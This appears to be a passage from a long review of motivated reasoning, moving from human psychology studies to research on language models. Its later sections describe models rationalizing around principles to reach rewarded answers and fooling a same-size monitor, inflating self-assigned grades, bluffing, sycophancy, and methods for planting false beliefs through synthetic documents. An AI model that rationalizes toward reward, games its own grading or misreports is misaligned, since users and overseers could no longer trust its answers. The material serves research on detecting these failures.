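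More than 60 percent of people combined the two possibilities roughly as Bayes' rule requires. About 17 percent picked whichever cart fitted the ball better and reasoned as if it were the right one. The higher payment for X raised the average reported probability of X by 1.7 points overall, 0.5 points among those who combined the possibilities, and 8.4 points among those who picked one cart.

A numerical example shows why a small preference can have such different effects. Suppose the ball is purple, and the proportions of purple balls are:

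| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 30% |
| Cart B | 25% | 80% |

If the carts and urns are all equally likely, cart B fits slightly better, with 52.5 percent purple balls overall compared with 50 percent for cart A. Someone who uses only the better-fitting cart gives X a probability of 0.25/1.05, or 24 percent, while someone who combines the carts gives it 46 percent. Suppose a preference leads both people to give X 1.2 times its proper weight. Cart A now seems to fit better, so the person who uses one cart moves from 24 to 74 percent, while the person who combines them moves only from 46 to 51 percent.

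Someone who picks a single explanation might never notice the preference, because it only has to tip the choice between two explanations that fit almost equally well. After that, the chosen explanation has most of the influence on what the person believes. In Qiao's theory, the effect should be larger when the fit is this close. The experiment found a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant. The share of people who pick one explanation is also uncertain, since the estimate rose to about a third when Qiao allowed different groups to answer with different amounts of random error.

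### Whether people notice their own bias

People notice motivated reasoning more easily in others than in themselves. In a survey by Thaler, most respondents correctly predicted that other people would place too much trust in news that favored their party or their own performance. In 2002, the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross coined the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. In one of their studies, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of the bias that produces such ratings. Most insisted that their ratings had been accurate.

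Pronin and Matthew Kugler later traced the blind spot partly to how people look for bias. People judge whether others are biased by their behavior, but judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive. If bias works by affecting what comes to mind, as Kunda argues, introspection may find only sincere reasoning. Someone who sees that a colleague always rates her own proposals highly has better evidence of bias than the colleague can get by examining her own thoughts.

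Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested people on several well-known reasoning errors and asked how prone they and others were to each. People with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. People who thought they were less biased than others did no better on the tests. The study mainly concerned errors such as neglecting base rates, so it is weaker evidence about errors that arise from wishes.

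Ability could even make motivated reasoning worse, by helping people find faults in evidence they dislike. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported such an effect in 2017, after giving 1,111 American adults a table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream improved and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it improved and 21 got worse. Only 75 percent of those who used the cream improved, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't, but the cream looks successful at first because 223 is the largest number.

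People who were better with numbers were more likely to get this right. In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In this version, the people who were best with numbers tended to get the answer right only when it suited their politics. As a result, Democrats and Republicans with strong numerical skills disagreed more than those with weak ones.

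Kahan's well-known finding is doubtful. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. Kahan's experiment also has the problem that Thaler tried to avoid, since a person with prior reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may sensibly check her arithmetic when a table seems to show the opposite. The safer conclusion is that numerical ability doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning, rather than that it makes them more prone to it.

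In experiments published in 2011, Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely gave some people a test with the answers printed at the bottom of the page. These people scored higher than people without the answers, which suggests that many looked. They then predicted their scores on another test, which they could see had no answers, and expected to do about as well again, despite plain evidence of where their earlier success came from. They kept overpredicting even when this cost them money.

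In 2015, the same four researchers reported that the inflated predictions faded only after people had taken several tests without access to the answers. When those people got another chance to cheat, they overpredicted again. They had corrected one belief about their ability without getting better at recognizing how they had formed it. Independent replication is especially important because Gino and Ariely also co-wrote a 2012 paper on dishonesty that its journal retracted over evidence of fabricated data.

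The project agent might go through the same cycle. If repeated failures lowered its estimate to 0.30 but did not change the process that had raised it, its estimate for the next kind of project could rise in the same way.

### Denial of illness and delusions

Brain damage can leave people unaware of even obvious facts about themselves. Some patients paralyzed on one side by a stroke insist that they can move normally, a condition called anosognosia. A patient may say she has just clapped when only one of her hands moved. In a related condition, Anton syndrome, people blinded by damage to the visual cortex say they can see, and describe surroundings they have unknowingly made up.

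Comfort is unlikely to fully explain anosognosia. The condition is more common when damage to the right half of the brain paralyzes the left side of the body, but people have at least as much reason to deny a paralyzed right arm. Language problems after damage to the left half of the brain make some patients hard to question, which may exaggerate the difference. Putting cold water in a patient's left ear, which stimulates the balance system, can also briefly restore awareness of the paralysis, presumably without changing what the patient wants to believe.

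Another explanation is that the patient's brain still predicts the movement she intends, but the damage prevents it from registering that the movement didn't happen. She then experiences the prediction as if it were an observation. Asking her to try again doesn't help, because each attempt produces a new prediction and her brain again fails to register that she didn't move.

A different view of the same fact may help. In 2009, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues described a woman who denied her paralysis. When they showed her a video of herself, she immediately acknowledged that she was paralyzed, and her awareness lasted. A single case can't establish a treatment, but this one suggests that she could still judge whether someone was paralyzed. The fault affected the information she got from trying to move, which the video didn't depend on.

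Some delusions may involve a fault in judgment as well. In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to her. Max Coltheart and colleagues attribute this to two separate faults. The first is the loss of the usual emotional response to familiar faces, which makes the idea of an impostor occur to her. The second prevents her from rejecting the idea when friends and doctors give her good reasons to. They infer the second fault because some patients lose the same emotional response without developing the delusion.

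Researchers know much less about the second fault than about the first, and some explain delusions without it. But if Coltheart and colleagues are right, one fault can produce a strange belief and a separate fault can take away the ability to evaluate it. A person with only the first fault could notice that something was wrong with her reaction to her husband's face. A person with both would have to use her impaired judgment to assess the evidence that it was impaired.

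Like pilots short of oxygen, these patients may have no sense that anything is wrong, although reward did not necessarily cause their errors. The patient who can't tell that her arm is motionless gets an answer when she asks herself whether it moved.

### What helps

Asking people to be objective does little to reduce their bias. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposing results on whether it deters murder. People tended to find the study they agreed with more convincing, even when the researchers had told them to be fair and unbiased. They were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

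This question, known as considering the opposite, directs attention to evidence that a biased search leaves out. The project agent could ask how it would have interpreted a missed deadline on a rival's project. But the method still depends on the agent's own imagination, and an agent that easily invents excuses for its own projects could also invent reasons why the rival's case is different.

Having to justify a judgment to others can also reduce errors. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and Jae Kim, such people also predicted a stranger's answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence. In two of Tetlock's experiments, accountability helped when people learned of it before seeing the evidence but had no effect on their judgments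 when they learned of it afterward, presumably because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly.

Accountability can also make judgments worse. People who expected to justify their predictions about someone were more easily influenced by irrelevant details, because they thought harder about everything they had read. Kunda concludes that wanting to be accurate helps only if people have a better way of reasoning available and recognize that it is better. The people in these experiments had no reason to prefer one conclusion, so the results show that accountability reduces carelessness, but not how well it works when people want a particular conclusion to be true.

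Scoring forecasts gives people feedback that is harder to reinterpret. From 2011 to 2015, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They scored thousands of volunteers' forecasts of world events by squared error. Less than an hour of training on how to start from base rates and avoid common biases improved scores by roughly 6 to 11 percent relative to untrained forecasters. Everyone in the tournament received scores, so this figure measures the effect of the training, not the scoring. Most forecasters had little personal stake in the events, whereas the project agent forecasts its own success.

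Paying people for accuracy has mixed effects. The people in Thaler's experiment earned more for accurate ratings but still trusted flattering messages too much, and paying for accurate predictions did not stop people from overpredicting in the study by Chance and colleagues. But when Zimmermann told people that they would need an accurate estimate in a month, bad news lowered their later estimates by 12 points more than it did without the warning. He ran this version more than a year after the main experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, his result fits an experiment by Christoph Drobner, described by Qiao, in which people were too optimistic only when they didn't expect to learn the truth soon.

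People in Zimmermann's experiment were warned before they had begun to forget, but payment can also help later. When he unexpectedly offered much more money for recalling feedback, those who had received bad news remembered it more accurately than under the smaller payment. At least some of them still had the information but had not been making the effort to retrieve it.

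## Reasoning toward rewarded answers in language models

The tilting formula predicts how reward shifts a language model's answers, but not whether the model's estimates also shift. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can search it for the kind of motivated reasoning that Kunda describes in people.

### Arguing around an instruction

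Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded a model for certain answers and then gave it principles that called for the opposite. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, such as explaining how to rob a bank. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending, respectively, the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff and the larger, later payoff.

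Training ran for ten rounds. In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and training favored the highest-scoring response over the lowest-scoring one. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, training did not reward or punish the reasoning itself.

In all five settings, the models broke the opposing principles more often as training went on, and they increasingly argued in their reasoning that the principles allowed the rewarded answer. One model was required to favor long-term value but recommended the immediate payoff. It reinterpreted a principle about helpfulness and played down the later payoff by suggesting that it might not be needed in a year. Another argued that a racist essay would do good by angering people and so bringing about social change.

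To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). One of them also rated 50 examples by hand. The two ratings were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46, but in one case one rating was 1 and the other was 5. All 50 examples came from a single round of one advice setting, so the agreement is weaker evidence about the ratings for harmful requests.

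Howe and Carroll's instructions may have contributed to the result. In the advice settings, they asked the model for what it thought was the right response before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend an answer it has already given. When they simply told the models to follow the principles, compliance improved, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. They ran each experiment once, on one model. All the training data in each setting also conflicted with the later principles, whereas ordinary training would contain far fewer such conflicts.

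### Whether an equal can tell

Howe and Carroll also tested whether a model of the same size could catch the violations, using the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the reward training, as the monitor. They counted how often it correctly flagged an answer when it saw only the principles and the answer, but approved the same answer after also reading the reasoning. This error became more common over training in all five settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, when used as the monitor, made this error in at most 2 of about 60 cases, however long the monitored model had been trained.

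The small monitor had no reward at stake, so a shared bias can't explain its mistakes. The arguments were good enough to mislead a model of its ability. A trained model reviewing its own reasoning would have the same ability and might also share the bias, although Howe and Carroll didn't test this. Passing difficult cases to a stronger monitor only partly solves the problem, because a small monitor has no basis for passing on an argument that convinces it.

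The result suggests a better order for reviewing a decision. If the project agent has a rule against funding anything with less than a 50 percent chance of success, it could compare the decision with that rule and the record of past projects before it reads its own argument for an exception.

Motivated reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Howe and Carroll point out that a model could actually reach its answer through the distorted argument it writes, making the text faithful but still misleading. Training a model to record its reasoning accurately would not correct the distortion.

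### Reasons that leave out the cause

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether a model's internal activity reveals an influence that its written reasons omit. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint that pointed to one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer inserted as if the model had already given it, or a data tag that marked an option as correct. They sorted the responses by comparing the two answers:

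| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A different option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | A different option | The same answer as before |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

A reader who sees only the response to the hinted question can't easily tell a motivated answer from an aligned one, because both end with the hinted option and may give plausible reasons for it. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin left out responses that mentioned the hint, so that the detectors couldn't rely on the model admitting its influence.

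They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that identify a property from a model's internal activations. The probes could partly predict whether a model's answer would be motivated before the model had written any reasoning. When given one motivated case and one other case, the probes ranked the motivated case higher 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These early probes separated motivated from aligned answers about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the complete reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for the Llama model.

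Another set of probes tried to recover which option the hint had favored. In one test with the Qwen model, their accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25 percent in the middle, and 95 percent near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer. But probes could also recover the hint when the model didn't follow it, so recovering it doesn't prove that it caused the answer. The evidence for causation comes from the change between the paired answers. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open what the probes detect, which might include the model's uncertainty about its answer.

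A model can therefore contain information that it can't use as a reason. The researchers could extract this information because they had thousands of paired answers to train a classifier on. A model that answers one hinted question has no such pairs, and rereading its reasoning doesn't help because the hint doesn't appear in it. The model could create a pair by answering the question again in a new session without the hint. This works for an influence in the prompt, but past rewards aren't in the prompt, so the model can't remove them this way. It would need an answer from a copy of itself that had not received those rewards.

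Written reasoning can reflect real changes in a model's internal answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, in *Reasoning Theater*. On easy questions that mainly required recall, probes could identify the final answer long before a monitor could find it in the text. On difficult science questions, the models' internal answers developed more as they wrote. The models backtracked or announced sudden insights almost only in responses where the probes showed large changes of belief, so these moments seem to reflect real uncertainty.

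### Models that grade their own work

A stronger pull arises when a model's assessment of its work sets its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short proof that manipulation then wins. Suppose the highest possible reward in each round is 1, the model can always get it by manipulating the measurement, and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. If γ is the weight on each later round relative to the one before, permanent manipulation is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing honest work once and manipulating from then on is worth at most

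r + γ/(1 − γ),

which is lower by 1 − r. A model that grades itself can always write down the top grade, so the proof applies to it.

Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarize news articles. In the control condition, an external score set the reward. In a second condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In a third, the grade was the reward. The model grades itself in both the second and third conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of using that grade as the reward.

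The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score for its summaries stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Its grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 on average. When the grades no longer affected the reward, this gap was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for arithmetic and film reviews.

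The remaining 0.55 is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the external score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary can score well below 1. The difference between the two conditions is more informative, because both used the same score. Inflation also didn't always replace learning, since Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades while still getting about 75 percent of the problems right.

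### Whether the belief moved or only the report

Inflated grades don't show that a model thinks its summaries are good, since it may only have learned to write the top grade. The models in Howe and Carroll's experiment might likewise have represented the principles correctly while making arguments to get around them. A model's actions would show the difference, because a project agent that had only learned to report 0.76 would still use 0.30 when betting and planning.

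Researchers can look for this difference by asking the question in a form that training did not reward, by checking whether the model relies on the claim in other tasks, or by reading its internal activations. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the first method on shopping assistants before and after training for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, the share of responses claiming that it did rose from 20.9 percent before training to 84.5 percent after. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

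Liang and colleagues estimated the models' beliefs separately from their claims, using the probabilities the models assigned to multiple-choice answers. After training, the claims depended much less on these probabilities. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The probabilities are also a kind of answer, but one that the training had not directly rewarded.

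Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, provide evidence from inside a model. Their model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The reward was b for saying that it followed, without proof. It was r for saying that it did not follow, but only if the model also gave a correct list of everything that did. If the model gets the list right with probability p, bluffing pays better when

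b > pr.

In the simpler version of the task, p was 0.77 before training. With r set to 1, a bluff therefore earned more reward on average than an honest attempt once b exceeded 0.77. Honesty never collapsed when pr was greater than b, and it collapsed when pr was far enough below b. In the simpler version, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before the reward training and could still use it, without refitting, to read the truth from a model whose honesty had collapsed. The model must therefore have kept much the same internal representation of the truth.

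Larger models also show gaps between belief and report. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares early and late stages of reward training in OpenAI's o3 line of models. In one test, a model could succeed only by falsifying figures for a regulator. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on its honesty early in training but a large effect late in training. In 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its Claude Opus 5 model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

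Sometimes a model calculates the correct answer but gives the one that training rewarded. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a geometry problem whose answer was 24, although faulty training data had rewarded 48. The model repeatedly calculated 24 and then wrote 48. It remarked on the mistake several times but still gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic traced this answer to an internal feature that was already active when the model read the problem. The model could notice the conflict because a short calculation contradicted the rewarded answer. There may be no such calculation to contradict an inflated estimate of a project's chances.

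Other kinds of training seem to change more than the report. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures and tested false claims that those figures would have accepted. They also tested a version with emergent misalignment, a broad shift toward harmful behavior that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Their probe scale runs from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one:

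| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering as a historical figure | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe scores in the last row are for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Still, a model trained to answer as a historical figure mostly changed what it said, while the misaligned model also changed internally and reasoned from the false claims. The character-trained model defended its claims as firmly as the misaligned one, though it had changed much less internally, so neither kind of test is enough alone. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear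 in text. They also trained mainly on examples rather than rewards, so their results show that training can change something like a belief, but not how often rewards do so.

### Agreement with users

Sycophancy is harder to classify, because a user's opinion can be evidence as well as pressure. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7 percent of the time on average. A model that agrees might have answered wrongly anyway, so *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion. Even then, *BASIL* (2025) points out that a changed answer may be a reasonable response to new information.

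Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate the user's effect as a source of information from the user's effect as an audience. They tested four 2026 models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, on questions that the models could answer correctly. The model was told either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. A false claim from the user shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

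The models followed false claims from other sources too, and did so more often when the prompt described the source as more accurate. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* found that users' claims of expertise made almost no difference, though it tested different models and a weaker sign of reliability.

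These results are evidence against the idea that the models know the truth and conceal it to please whoever is reading. Approval could still be the original cause. Training that rewarded agreement could have taught a model to give users' claims too much weight, and the habit could persist when no user is watching. Reward would then have distorted how the model weighs evidence, much as a payoff acts like evidence in Mayraz's model. But the private grader saw only the model's answers, so the experiment can't show that the model's beliefs changed.

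The same tendency also lets models learn from good information. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of users' suggestions, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted fewer suggestions from credible sources (27 percent compared with 98 percent). Half of these suggestions were correct. In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. A similar repair might make the project agent less responsive to its owner's optimism, but also to an accountant's report that only 30 of its last 100 projects had succeeded.

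## Whether language models notice altered beliefs and internal states

When reward training distorts a model's belief, researchers often can't say exactly what changed or what the model would otherwise have believed. They can avoid this problem by altering a model themselves and then testing whether it notices. Some plant a false belief through training, and others disturb the model's internal state while it runs. Both kinds of experiment test an ability that an agent would need to find corruption by looking inward. This ability is more basic than detecting motivated reasoning, which these experiments don't test because reward doesn't steer the error.

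### Planting a false belief

In synthetic document finetuning, developers plant a belief in a language model by training it on generated documents that presuppose the belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method on Llama 3.3 70B, usually with one false claim at a time. They began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then generated ideas for documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text. Afterward, they questioned Llama without showing it any of the documents.

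They planted 24 facts in four grades of plausibility. The last two grades depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training data ends:

| Grade | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022 |
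| Event after the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against the Syrian government failed in December 2024 |

A model might repeat a planted claim without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. The second is robustness, or whether the belief survives scrutiny and argument. The third is whether the model's internal activations represent the claim the same way as true statements.

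For comparison, the researchers also tried to convince the original model with a persuasive system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before a conversation. Both methods led models to apply most of the false facts widely, though egregious ones were harder to plant. The results differed when the models had a reason to doubt what they had learned.

### Asking the model to find the error

Slocum and colleagues told the finetuned model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This weakened the planted beliefs only slightly. When they asked about the Kansas vote, the model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. A model that had only read the false account in its prompt was given the same instruction and correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. The instruction could therefore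 help a model reject a false account when its true belief was still intact.

They also showed the finetuned model a passage containing the planted claim and asked what was false in it. The model often identified the least plausible claims but typically missed the others. In the Kansas example, it flagged a detail about an abortion ban, but its answer still stated that the amendment had passed. In some cases, the model found errors better when told that another model had written the passage, much as people notice bias more easily in others.

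In another test, a second language model argued against the planted belief for four turns by pointing out contradictions. The finetuned model usually kept its position, and often tried to persuade its opponent by citing details from the invented world. Outside facts that conflicted with the belief didn't have much effect either. The model tended to reply that the matter was more nuanced, vaguely enough that both claims could be true.

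More reasoning had almost no effect on a model's belief in planted facts. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They prompted it to think in up to 30 steps, to reason more rigorously, or to imagine spending a full working day on the question, and in some runs they forced it to write a fixed amount of reasoning. None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the planted facts. In one example, the model's reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases. The tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens (short pieces of text) because longer reasoning was only repetition.

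An appendix reports tests of whether telling the model more about the set-up makes it more suspicious. The mildest instructions only told the model to scrutinize its knowledge. A stronger version added that some of its recent answers had supported a false belief. The strongest said that finetuning had given it the belief, so it should question even what it deeply believed to be true. The extra information raised doubt only slightly. Explaining the technique itself, either in the prompt or through earlier training on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about it, made no difference.

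A general warning gives a model little reason to doubt any particular belief. If an agent is 99 percent sure of each of a thousand beliefs and learns that someone has planted one of them, its confidence in each should fall only to about 98.9 percent. But the instructions in these experiments linked the warning to the question that followed, so the model had reason to doubt its answer more than this.

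Slocum and colleagues also asked models to name the false fact they had recently learned. Models trained only on the synthetic documents could sometimes do this, but they named the planted fact about as often when asked for a true fact they had recently learned. The training had made the subject unusually prominent, and the models showed no sign of detecting that the claim was false. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data, together with a marker at the start of each synthetic document, almost entirely removed the models' ability to name the planted fact.

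Outside evidence worked better than any of these methods. When a simulated web search returned a detailed, true account, belief in the planted fact fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account also persuaded the original model, even though it had the correct information. Authoritative documents in general influenced these models, so accepting a correction doesn't show that they could tell it was true.

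### Why egregious falsehoods are easier to catch

A model is more likely to notice a planted falsehood if it conflicts with other things the model knows. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, much of what the model has learned about orbits would be wrong, and training on 40,000 documents can't revise all of it. To test the role of plausibility, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to each false answer before this training. That probability predicted how well the false fact took hold, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most measures, meaning it accounted for more than half the variation between facts.

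A model may not notice even an obviously false belief until someone asks the right question. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model had the information needed to detect the error but didn't use it when solving problems.

A false claim planted about an event after the model's knowledge cutoff conflicts with little that the model knows. The original model often found such claims plausible already, partly because they were denials of surprising real events. Consistency checks are therefore unlikely to expose the false claims, just as they miss the project agent's estimate of 0.76.

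Tests of the model's internal states follow the same pattern. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on simple true and false statements about other subjects, then applied it to the planted facts. For all but the most egregious facts, it tended to classify the planted claim as true and the correct one as false. It did the same for models that had only read the claim in a prompt and dropped it under pressure, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief is deep.

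They therefore tried a harder test with what they call adversarial probes. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and collected 20 more facts that they hadn't planted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 facts, with the correct answers, and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed every event after the cutoff and three of the five before it. For those facts, they found no single direction in the model's activations that separated the planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

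Even when a probe detects a planted fact, the model may not doubt that fact. One of these probes relied partly on signs that a statement was normal or unsurprising, probably because the synthetic documents described their facts as surprising much more often than ordinary web pages do.

These were not the most capable models even in 2025, and newer ones may be better at questioning what they have learned. But when Slocum and colleagues tested several families of models, the planted beliefs were at least as firm in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

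Thousands of documents also resemble evidence to the model. A person who had read 40,000 consistent reports of the Kansas result would have good reason to believe them. But clear warnings made surprisingly little difference. Some documents began with a statement that they were synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Models could easily identify these documents as false when asked directly, yet training on them still planted all but the egregious facts. Training failed completely to plant a fact when it used conversations in which the model was told to pretend that the fact was true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model then learned to play a role instead of changing its beliefs.

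### False facts in the prompt

A model can keep a claim in a prompt separate from its own knowledge because the claim has a visible source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to remove this separation. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different facts, where each document followed a special tag containing the fact it was about. They then put a new false fact in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

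On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and to 86 percent after training on 10,000. The original model often went along with the false fact, but it almost always said where the fact had come from. The trained model invented supporting details and sometimes dismissed the truth as outdated. But when a user twice insisted that the model was wrong, it gave up the belief more readily than models with a fact planted by ordinary synthetic document finetuning.

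In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, events after the cutoff were among the hardest planted facts for probes to detect. But here, with the claims in the prompt, the trained model was most likely to attribute claims about such events to their source, because it had no other knowledge of them. Keeping track of where a claim came from can therefore expose a falsehood that fits with everything else the model believes, though the model usually has no record of the source once training has stored the claim in its weights.

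Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs of disbelief with a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say. In the original model, a false fact in the tag produced words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the trained model, a false fact produced these words no more than a true one did. They then rewarded the model for never citing the tag, which made it cite the prompt even less. They warn that this reward may have taught the model not to mention the source without changing how much it believed the fact.

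Models trained in the ordinary way on a single planted fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a river that doesn't exist, while the model trained on many facts in tags kept most of it. A planted belief can thus show up as errors in unrelated judgments. But a model couldn't find these errors by asking itself whether the river was real, because the training damaged its ability to answer.

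### Injecting a concept into a running model

Researchers can also alter a model's internal state without training it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by concept injection, which means adding the activation pattern for a concept while the model runs. To find the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations when it read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. If v is this pattern and h is the normal activation at a chosen layer of the network, the injection replaces h with

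h + sv,

where s is the strength. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

A model could also answer correctly without observing its own state, for example by starting to write about bread, reading its own words, and inferring that bread was the injected thought. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. He also required the report to depend on the internal state it described. Injection makes this testable because the experimenter controls that state.

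Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions, which were a moderate injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Weaker injections usually went unnoticed, while stronger ones could dominate the answer or make it incoherent. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything but was clearly influenced. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added that the ocean remained calm. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one, but some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often gave false alarms.

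The low false-alarm rate makes a detection informative, but failing to detect anything is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. Suppose the project agent had the same abilities and thought there was a 10 percent chance that someone had injected a thought. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. At that rate, a detection would raise the agent's probability to 43 percent, and detecting nothing would lower it only to about 8 percent.

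The agent would also have to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have judged whether it had intended the word partly by checking its earlier internal state, so altering that state misled it. An agent that tested its estimate of 0.76 against its earlier thoughts could be misled in the same way if reward had distorted those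 thoughts too.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model may contain more information about a disturbance than its answers reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped before asking about them. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own words. When the prompt didn't explain how the model might detect an injection, injecting a concept raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability was 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

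They also translated the activity in intermediate layers into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. When a concept was injected, the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent in some late layers, then fell sharply in the last two or three. Under the best prompt, the model could also identify the injected concepts "death" and "truth" more than 85 percent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread".

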